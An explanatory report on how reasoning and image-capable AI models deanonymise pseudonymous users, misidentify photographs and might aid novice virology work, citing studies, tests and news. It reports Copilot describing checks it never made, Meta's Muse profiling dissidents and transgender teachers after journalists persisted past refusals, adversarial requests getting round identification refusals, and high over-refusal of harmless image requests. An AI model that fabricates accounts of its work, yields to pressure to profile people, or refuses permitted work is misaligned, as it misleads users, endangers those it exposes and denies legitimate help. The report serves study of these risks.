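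The table's two effort levels test the effect of reasoning more directly, because the same model did the checking with more or less reasoning. High effort made no real difference to the share of users found at 90% precision but raised it by nine percentage points at 99%. On a harder task, matching Reddit users only by the films they discussed, high effort raised the share from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper's analysis of larger candidate lists gives 33.0% at 99% precision, not 45.1%, for what appears to be the same Hacker News test. Even 33.0% is several times the share found by search alone.

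Wen and Li ran a cleaner comparison on the open web. They started with 822 people who had identified themselves in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and collected facts from pages those people had linked to. They had a language model write a fictional interview with each person, modelled on Anthropic's interviews. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, but knew who each person was. They then asked several models to identify the person, using up to ten searches.

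Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased the share of people it identified from 24.8% to 38.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra's share rose from 38.9% with no reasoning to 48.1% at the highest setting. The models' searches suggest why. With more reasoning, the models were far more likely to think of a candidate and search for that person by name, and the right name appeared in their search results more often. Once it did, they identified the person in 91.2% of cases.

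The same figures also show that identification doesn't depend only on reasoning. Terra with no reasoning did as well as GPT-5 Mini with a lot of it, and took 13 seconds instead of 127, so a better underlying model can make up for less reasoning. Even without web search, three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the people, presumably because those people were in the models' training data. Most of the 822 people were not obscure, and the largest groups were journalists, filmmakers and company founders or chief executives. A model would be much less likely to identify a pharmacist in Leeds this way.

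### How many of the names would be wrong

The researchers could check the identity of every person in these tests, and most of these people had made their identity public themselves. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to find than the average pseudonymous user, even after editing, because they never had much reason to be careful. The team argues that this mainly inflates recall, and sees no reason why a well-calibrated system should make more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about test users.

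Even if that is right, the 90% precision would not carry over. Suppose someone runs the agent on 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, and only 100 of the owners have left enough traces to be found. At 67% recall, the agent names 67 of them correctly. If it names people wrongly at the same rate as in the Hacker News test, 25 in 338, it gives about 74 wrong names across the 1,000 accounts. Only 67 of its 141 names are right, so precision falls to about 48%, although the agent is no worse than before.

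The paper has a formula for this. If *s* is the share of people who can be found, *r* the recall among them, *w* the rate of wrong names among them, and *u* the rate of wrong names among everyone else, then

precision = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + s × w + (1 − s) × u)

The example sets both *w* and *u* to 25 in 338, or 7.4%. The value for *u* is an assumption, because the Hacker News test included nobody who couldn't be found. The true value could be higher, because when the right person can't be found, only lookalikes remain. The agent gave a wrong name for 25 of the 111 test users it failed to identify. At that rate, it would give about 210 wrong names in the example, and precision would be only 24%. The true value could also be lower, because people who can't be found often reveal little, which may lead the agent to give no name. On the Reddit career forum, it made one wrong guess in 36.

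An attacker can also respond by raising the confidence threshold, which keeps precision high but means naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues studied this with the Reddit histories they had split in time, adding 5,000 people who had no match among the candidates. They report that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

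That claim is much stronger than the data support. To reach 90% precision when matches are so rare, the system could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. The team tested about 5,000 such people, so the estimate must depend on a threshold at which the system named none of them. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.06%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right. The experiment does show that a cautious attacker can avoid most mistakes when matches are moderately rare.

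Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the test that started from LinkedIn profiles, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but it suggests that a forum's size alone doesn't protect its users.

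How much a person has written matters more. In the film test, the system found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Occupation also matters. In Wen and Li's interviews, models confidently and correctly identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. This is probably because a professor's papers and research area are hers alone, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

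Whether 48% precision is good enough depends on who is using the agent. A newspaper would need much more evidence before printing a name. A man who wants to intimidate a critic, or a government making a list of dissidents, may not care that about half the names are wrong. A person the agent wrongly names may struggle to prove that the account isn't hers. Harkin (2026), in *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργεί το δικαίωμα στην ανωνυμία*, mentions an investigation in which the New York Times used AI techniques to argue that Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, was probably the British computer scientist Adam Back. Back denies it, and there is no confirmed answer to check the claim against.

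### Refusals, redaction and limits on scraping

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly outsiders can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. AI companies could watch for people using their models to unmask accounts, and train the models to refuse. The researchers are pessimistic about these company measures because their own system works by summarising, searching and ranking, which are also ordinary uses of the models. Download limits would probably help against someone trying to unmask a whole forum, but they would do little to protect a single user from an enemy who can read her comments page by page.

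Wen and Li used 12 model set-ups to test several defences on 143 of their fictional interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, so the average success rate started high.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages, which are then removed | 35.1% |
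| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |
| The model receives an instruction not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking names is the usual way to prepare conversations for publication, but at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people in masked conversations. The software looks for names, while most of the clues are in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and the years it took. Adding false details worked better, although some reasoning models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors, and kept the right candidate. Researchers also can't publish interviews filled with invented facts. Removing the passages that a specially trained model selects seems the most promising approach. It protected people almost as well as false details did and changed less than 3% of the text, though Wen and Li haven't yet tested it against new attackers or on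 other groups of people.

The instruction to protect privacy worked best on average, but its results varied the most between models. GPT-5.6 Terra named nobody at its highest reasoning setting, while Llama 4 Maverick still named someone in 139 of the 143 cases. When models withheld the name, 58% of their answers still described the person, for example by job, institution and field of research, which might be enough for the user to finish the search by hand.

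thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts* notes that AI unmasking may have limited practical effect on people who already protect their anonymity by keeping their accounts separate and giving away few personal details. It also reports that Lermen's team declined to demonstrate the system and wouldn't say whether they had tried it outside the study. Their ethical reasons are good, but as a result nobody has published the system's accuracy on people who were really trying to hide.

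Daniel Paleka, one of the lead authors, claimed less than some headlines did. According to WIBC's *Think Your Online Identity Is Hidden?*, he said the models' advantage is speed and cost, and that they aren't "superhuman investigators." The models can't reliably identify people from writing style alone, so the pharmacist risks less by posting jokes than by mentioning her conference.

A user can have less control over what she reveals to a chatbot. Some people send their questions through a service that hides their account from the AI company. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether the company could still identify who wrote them. With a 10% false acceptance rate, its attack re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a collection of programming chats, but for only about 10% in a general collection. Rewriting the text still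 left users largely vulnerable. That false acceptance rate is high for a search through thousands of users, for the same reason that precision fell in the example of 1,000 accounts.

### Meta's Muse and users without expertise

In March 2026, Paleka said that repeating his team's study would take considerable technical expertise, but that ordinary users might find it much easier within a few years. An informal test suggests that it had already become somewhat easier by the autumn. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book trips and shop for its user. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона* (SecurityLab, 2026) describes how journalists at the investigative outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking Muse to find people.

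The journalists asked Muse to find members of vulnerable or controversial groups, including Iranian dissidents, transgender teachers and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts for each request. In separate tests of pseudonymous accounts, it named a person whose identity news reports had withheld for fear of harassment, and linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It also matched a private Instagram profile to a real person, using the username and information from the open web. Muse sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but often complied when the journalists persisted.

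These are a few successes with no count of failures, so they are weak evidence of how often Muse is right. Muse's access to data may also have mattered more than its reasoning, because it can search posts, comments and former usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which other companies' assistants generally can't. Muse was also a new product rather than an existing feature upgraded with a better model.

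Meta's terms forbid using its AI to violate someone's privacy or carry out surveillance. But the technical safeguards that SecurityLab describes mostly protect Muse's user. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, and a second agent monitors its internet access and has to ask the user before sensitive actions. A woman whose old comments Muse collects for a stranger is not asked, and she may not have a Muse account.

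## Wrong answers about who or what is in a photograph

Most of the harms described so far come from a model being right about someone, although wrong guesses in deanonymisation can also harm people unconnected to the account. Wrong answers about photographs can do harm too, by placing a disaster in the wrong country or connecting a stranger's name to a killing. Better reasoning doesn't always help, because a reasoning model can support a false conclusion with real details from the picture.

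### How accurate clues lead to a wrong answer

In October 2024, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University later gave the picture to several chatbots and asked who took it, where and when. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes how two of them tried to answer.

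Perplexity identified a number plate that suggested Spain, buildings typical of southern Europe and muddy brown water. It searched for floods that matched these clues and correctly named the place, the date and the photographer. Grok's research mode used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to the words "Venice Beach" on somebody's shirt. It compared Venice Beach in California with Venice in Italy and answered that the picture showed floods in the Italian city, because the other clues pointed to Europe.

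Most of Grok's clues were accurate. The buildings looked southern European, the streets were under water, and Venice is known for flooding. Clues like these are persuasive because a reader can check each one against the picture. But they also have to rule out other places. Most of them fit Valencia equally well, and a reader who hasn't thought of Valencia won't notice. The Tow Center found that once a model had the wrong place, it often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

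The way chatbots search adds to the problem. A reverse image search engine compares colours, shapes and textures, so it can find other copies of the same picture. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description, which may fit thousands of other pictures. o4-mini-high, using deep research, attributed a photograph of a house wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to the early weeks of Russia's war in Ukraine. Both that photograph and one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv could be described as showing a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. Anyone who shared the Moroccan picture as evidence of Russian shelling would spread a falsehood and help people who want to dismiss real photographs of the shelling as fakes.

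A model's explanation may not describe what it did. Given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot reported checks it had never made. It claimed to have read location data from the file, searched three image search engines and checked US copyright records. The file was a screenshot and contained no location data. Copilot concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Few people would believe that, but the same invented checks would look convincing next to a more plausible location.

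### Fourteen complete answers from 280 queries

In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center tested seven chatbots: ChatGPT with o4-mini-high, ChatGPT with GPT-5 Thinking, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers used ten pictures by photojournalists at well-known agencies, showing the kind of news event that often attracts misinformation. They asked each chatbot whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. An answer counted as a full success only if it gave the right location, date and photographer.

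Answers to only 14 of the 280 queries, or 5%, met that standard. GPT-5 met it just over a quarter of the time. If all the models received the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 complete answers, and the other six gave about three between them.

The standard is strict, since someone who wants to know whether a picture shows Gaza doesn't need the photographer's name. The models were best at identifying locations, then dates, then photographers. *M4FC* (2025), which tested models on images that fact-checkers had examined, also found dates harder for them than places. Still, the comparison with older tools is fair, because according to CJR a fact-checker could have found all three details reasonably quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. GPT-5 may have done better partly because it sometimes seemed to run such a search itself.

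All seven models also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. o4-mini-high did this with six of the ten. GPT-5 dismissed a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, saying that a thorough search had not found it in reputable news outlets. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake. AFP (2025) reported that Gemini and Copilot had called a picture of a protest genuine, although AFP's analysis found that Gemini had generated it.

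Switching on deep research or extended thinking produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without deep research, the models were more likely to decline or express doubt. OpenAI saw something similar on PersonQA, its text-only set of questions about people. There, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also made things up in 33% of cases, compared with 16% for o1, because it made more claims overall. A professional who checks every claim may prefer the model that answers more often, but someone deciding whether to share a picture is probably better off with one that more often declines or expresses doubt.

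Nobody seems to have repeated the Tow Center's test with the models of late 2026, but *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test with newer models. It asked them whether the situation in each of 1,527 pictures, some of them AI-generated, had factual support, and marked both the verdict and the evidence given for it. With no search tools, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 76%, where guessing would give 50%, but only 3.7% of its answers gave sufficient evidence. The second figure is low partly because a model that can't look anything up has little evidence to cite.

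With search and image tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose only to 78%, and half of its answers now had sufficient evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash was more accurate, at 82%, but gave sufficient evidence in only 43% of its answers. About three quarters of GPT-5.5's verdicts were right, so in at least a quarter of all cases it reached the right verdict without sufficient evidence. Users therefore can't tell from the quality of an explanation whether the answer is correct, or assume that a correct answer is well supported.

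From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each new claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article on it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, most of them about pictures and videos. One video showed a blaze beside Glasgow's main railway station, but Grok said that it showed Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. ChatGPT chose the same wrong city and added a street name, a date in October 2024 and the Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first.

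Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were right, so its count can't be used to calculate an error rate. OpenAI objected that the testers had used its developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the files themselves. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Both companies are right that the trial differed from ordinary use. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then several chatbots had corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles. The retest is therefore weak evidence of what a user would have seen in the first hours of a rumour.

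Chatbots do better with written claims than with photographs. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked about three quarters of 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and they challenged the falsehoods more often than search engines did. A chatbot can find existing replies to many written claims, but a new photograph may have none.

Chatbots can still be useful for verifying pictures. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, has used them in his work. He told Michigan Public (2025) that they are good at recognising objects and patterns, such as the style of buildings or the types of car in a place. But he warned against casual use by people who can't tell when the chatbot is wrong.

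### "Unmasking" a federal agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, but within hours people were sharing pictures that seemed to show his whole face. AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, social media became flooded with AI fabrications* describes how one X user posted a picture of a masked officer and asked Grok to "remove this person's face mask". Grok returned a realistic picture of an unmasked man.

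The face in the image was not the agent's. A video of a masked man contains no information about the shape of his mouth or jaw, so an image generator has to invent them. It produces features that look natural beneath the visible eyes and forehead, but many different faces would fit. Farid said in The Independent's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* that AI enhancement of faces is not consistently reliable even in much better conditions, and that he did not think AI or any other technique could accurately reconstruct a face with half of it hidden. A better model would produce a sharper picture, but it would still have to invent the hidden features.

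People soon attached the name Steve Grove to the face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that they turned their anger on at least two men with that name, neither of whom had any link to the shooting. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He said that he doesn't live in Minnesota, doesn't work for ICE and has 20 inches of hair. The other man was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it was monitoring a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

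The Star Tribune, NPR and other news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Federal officials did not confirm the name, but PolitiFact (2026) noted that the officials' description of an earlier incident, in which a car dragged the agent, matched a court filing that named Ross.

It remains unclear how the name Grove became attached to the picture, and Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) could not determine this. Gizmodo reported that people appeared to be running the generated faces through facial recognition and getting false matches, but also suggested that the rumour may have started with the newspaper's publisher. False matches are a plausible explanation because facial recognition software looks for the most similar faces in a collection, and an invented face can easily resemble a real stranger. If the rumour started with the publisher instead,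 the name did not come from the generated picture, though the picture gave people a face to associate with it.

People also made similar mistakes that day without AI. Some posts used photographs of a former wrestler, also called Renee, as the victim's. Others used a photograph of a woman who had appeared with Good in a university's announcement of a poetry prize. So people might have named Steve Grove anyway. But the AI pictures spread widely. One post that paired them with the words "We need his name" had more than 1.3 million views. Its author later said he had deleted it after learning that the pictures were AI-generated, but AFP found that it was still visible.

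The incident is only a partial example of an old feature becoming harmful because the model behind it improved. Grok's picture-editing feature was new, and generating a face doesn't need a long chain of reasoning. The incident does resemble the Tow Center's cases, because the chatbot supplied missing information and presented it as clearly as what was in the picture.

Invented details can also distort the record of an event when nobody is trying to identify anyone. Later that month, federal agents shot Alex Pretti in the same city, and officials disagreed about whether he had been holding a gun. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) examined a sharpened still from a real video that people had shared thousands of times. The original video was blurry at that moment, and in the sharpened version one agent had no head or hands and a leg had merged into a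 gun on the ground. Viewers might have trusted the sharpened version more, although it was worse evidence of whether Pretti had been holding a gun.

### What refusing to identify people prevents

Developers test one safeguard in this area, a model's refusal to say who is in a picture. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, including questions about whether two pictures showed the same person.

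OpenAI reported how often o3 refused ordinary requests and adversarial ones, which try to get round the safeguard. OpenAI ran the same kind of test for ungrounded inference, such as guessing a woman's job from her face. A score of 1 means the model always refused.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifying a person, adversarial requests | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
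| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The reasoning that produces persuasive mistakes may also make refusals more reliable. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models apply its safety rules, and o3's improvement on o1 is consistent with that. However, o4-mini, also a reasoning model, did no better than o1 on adversarial ungrounded inference.

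But a refusal score counts a right name and a wrong name as the same failure, so it can't show how often a model names the wrong person when the safeguard fails. It also covers only requests that the model recognises as asking for someone's identity.

A user can often get a name for someone in a photograph from the surroundings rather than the face. Suppose a man is standing behind the counter of a village bakery, and the user asks where the bakery is and then who owns it. Neither question requires the model to recognise a face, and both have innocent uses. Both answers may be correct and the user may still misidentify the man, for example if he is the owner's brother-in-law.

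A real error in the Tow Center's test may have come about in a similar way. Most of the chatbots recognised that a photograph of Pope Leo XIV had been taken at the Vatican, but named him as one of his predecessors, usually Pope Francis. The researchers couldn't be sure why, but suggested that the models had seen many more pictures of the earlier popes. A model would have recognised a pope from the setting and clothes, and Francis was the most likely guess from its training data. The chatbots named the man while working out the date and source of the picture, although nobody had asked who he was.

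Refusals to identify people also don't stop a user from taking an altered picture to another service. A user who asks a chatbot to remove a mask isn't asking who the person is, and the chatbot's developer doesn't control separate facial recognition sites. Users have a reason to try those sites. Indicator, a publication that ran more than 100 tests of general AI tools on public figures in August 2025, says dedicated facial recognition usually gives the most accurate results. Facial recognition needs a picture of a real face to be that accurate.

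A developer could forbid edits that reveal hidden parts of a face, but the rule would also block someone who wants sunglasses removed from a wedding photograph. OpenAI's tests of image generation suggest that unnecessary refusals are already common. When o3 decided whether to call the image generator, the system avoided unsafe results in 98% of tests but fulfilled only 55% of harmless requests, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. The developer could also withdraw the feature. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Google removed an image-generation tool from Google Earth after misleading reconstructions made with it spread.

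Refusing to discuss people in photographs especially disadvantages blind users. From March 2023, Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with little or no sight, tested GPT-4V with a group that grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. They argued that sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. One wrote about hearing descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. OpenAI decided to work on describing faces without naming anyone, and hoped eventually to let blind users identify people as sighted people do.

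The argument for describing people to blind users is very strong, since descriptions give them what everyone else in the room already has. The argument for naming people is also strong, but it applies to fewer of the people pictured. A sighted woman recognises her colleagues, her neighbours and the prime minister, but not a stranger on a train. A tool that recognised only people who had agreed to it, such as a user's friends and family, would give much of the same benefit without letting anyone look up strangers. It would also make fewer mistakes, because it would choose among 50 faces rather than millions.

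Mistakes matter more to these users because they often can't check the answer against the picture. One tester said the model had very confidently told them about a menu item that didn't exist. Be My Eyes let users switch to a human volunteer, who could check a description or take over when the model failed. A volunteer can easily correct a mistake about a menu, but usually wouldn't know whether the person in a picture was the user's cousin.

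## Photographs of laboratory work and biological risk

A beginner in a laboratory can usually see that her experiment has failed, but she may not recognize the cause in what she sees. If she uploads a photograph, ChatGPT will suggest one. This could help a vaccine researcher, but also someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. Specialists tested the models for this ability rather than wait for users to discover it.

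In 2023, OpenAI reused its GPT-4 assessment of these risks for GPT-4V. In a footnote to the system card, it wrote that they were "not a key focus area" because image input "does not meaningfully alter" the model's capabilities in those areas.

The footnote is consistent with what OpenAI's outside testers found when they gave GPT-4V scientific images. The model could extract complex information from specialised figures in published papers, but it sometimes matched colours to the wrong labels, and its errors could sound authoritative. It misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structures, though it occasionally recognised poisonous mushrooms. OpenAI concluded that nobody should rely on it to identify dangerous substances.

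But scientists usually publish figures from experiments that worked, whereas a beginner who needs help has a picture of a failed one. The footnote also doesn't cite a test comparing the model's answers to laboratory questions with and without pictures, which would be necessary to support its claim.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, created it with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) recorded their results on 22 April 2025, six days after OpenAI released o3.

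Biologists can learn from a textbook how an experiment should go, but they mostly learn from experience why one has failed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this skill as essential to putting theory into practice. Specialists call such know-how tacit knowledge. Someone with bad intentions can already look up facts about viruses, but he probably has no experienced colleague who could look at a failed experiment. Testing a model on textbook facts would therefore not show whether it can give him the help he lacks.

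The team consulted virologists to make the test practical and extremely difficult, according to Time, which had early access to the study. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the version that report describes, 172 of 279 questions (about 62%) need an image.

About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22.1% on portions of the test, even though the questions were in their own specialties and they could use the internet. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, reports that o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. The table adds scores reported by *Time* and *Hindustan Times*.

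| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists with internet access | 22.1% |
| Biology novices with help from language models | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| The latest models in 2026, without a human | 55–61% |

The scores alone don't show how much of o3's lead came from reading pictures. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight sets of biology questions, including the text-only part of the VCT. o3 did about twice as well as the experts on that part too, so its lead doesn't depend on images. It also seems to read images well enough to keep that lead, which otherwise should have shrunk on the full test, where most questions need an image.

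That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote. A user describing a failed experiment in words has to know which details matter, and a beginner often doesn't. If she uploads a photograph, the model can pick out those details for her, much as o3 chose which parts of a street scene to enlarge.

Image-based troubleshooting had probably improved before reasoning models arrived. OpenAI uses a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, which also involve images, and keeps them out of its training data. All the models it compared in July 2025 scored above the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. That average can't be compared with the experts' 22.1%, which comes from a different set of questions. So the footnote's assumption was probably out of date before o3, and OpenAI's judgement about geolocation seems to have been too.

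### From a test score to a laboratory bench

Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who helped create the VCT, told Time that the results made him a "little nervous". He said that virtually anyone now had access to a nonjudgmental AI virology expert that might guide them through complex laboratory work.

VCT scores may overstate how much a model would help a novice. Each question comes with a suitable picture and a clear description of what the scientist did, because an expert wrote it. A novice has to notice the problem, photograph the right thing and supply the background. In the table, novices with help from language models scored 28%, far below the 55–61% that the latest models get without a human, which gives some idea of how much of a model's ability can be lost when a novice uses it. The novices may have used weaker models, which would explain part of the difference.

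Users also have to recognise bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has recorded the memories of people from cold war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong. On the VCT, o3 gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Suppose a project runs into five problems as hard as the test's questions, and the user gets one answer to each. At o3's rate, the chance that all five answers are right is under 2%. At 60% accuracy, it would be about 8%. These figures are not a forecast, because many real problems are easier than the VCT questions and a user whose repair fails can send another photograph. But they show why a model can beat nearly every expert on single questions and still leave a beginner unable to finish a project.

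A trained biologist is in a better position because she can discard suggestions that make no sense. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from the models than novices do. The VCT can't settle this because it measures how well the model answers, not how much it improves anyone's work.

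After o3's result, it was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work she could not otherwise do, according to a researcher who set out to test this directly. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published his reflections.

### 153 novices and eight weeks

The researcher worked with Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

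From late June to late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone towards goals that together modelled the production of a virus, though the virus was harmless. The organisers gave them safety training but no protocols, and didn't tell them which materials to use. The language-model group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The organisers had selected the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial tested the same generation of models that had outscored the virologists.

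The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a considerable benefit. The team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to finish. At the success rates it observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

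The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a further analysis that they had not planned in advance. Their statistical model allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, access may have made no difference, though the estimated chance of some benefit was 85.5%.

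The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

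The share of people who reached a step was also higher in the language-model group for 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. They suggest that the models helped people to get started, even if few of them finished.

### How much the photographs helped

Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for analysis, although the training before the trial had covered the models' image tools. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

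The photographs may still have been useful. Participants whose cells kept dying had more reason to send pictures, so the people who uploaded most may have been those with the most trouble. To find out what image upload adds, researchers would have to give everyone the same model and turn off image upload for a randomly chosen half. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, and the GPT-4V footnote lacked one too.

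Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how a skilled person holds and moves things, and people can recognise healthy cells more easily after seeing some. Over the eight weeks, the people with language models came to think less of the models' help, while those without grew more confident that the models would have helped them.

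The use of YouTube fits the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. But Hong and colleagues also found that models often gave wrong answers in a task that required analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a better model could remove it even if novices' manual skills stayed the same.

### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this by reviewing the participants' conversations and notebooks. They started with the choice of materials for one task, which a person can make correctly at a computer. In the language-model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most appeared to have failed during the lab work.

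According to their notebooks, many participants had ordered several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable method. Among the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

The 41% may overstate how many of the others could have succeeded with correct advice, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis attributes a good part of the failure to the models' answers rather than the novices' lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

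In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives their argument some support, since five people completed the core tasks without a language model. It also shows that basic skills can be far from common, since about 94% of the participants did not finish the tasks despite having a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

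Real misuse would be harder in other ways. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. Hindustan Times notes that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help people make a virus that causes disease. Doing that experiment openly would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

There doesn't yet seem to be a published laboratory trial with novices and models from 2026. Active Site has planned a follow-up for later in the year. The delay is a problem because four new leading models with better biological abilities came out in the six months the team took to publish its first results. The reanalysis can show that a newer model gives a better answer to an old question, but not what a novice would have done with that answer.

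The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of what result would be alarming. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from language models. The upper end of the first trial's estimate for a typical task was 2.62, well below five. The doubling is very uncertain because such outbreaks have few precedents, but the follow-up's result can be compared with the fivefold figure.

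### "High" capability as a precaution

On 17 July 2025, three weeks after the trial began and without waiting for it to finish, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the company must then apply stronger safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product at this level.

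The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and improvements that each looked minor might add up to a significant one. This reasoning is almost the reverse of that in the GPT-4V footnote, which dismissed a change because it seemed small.

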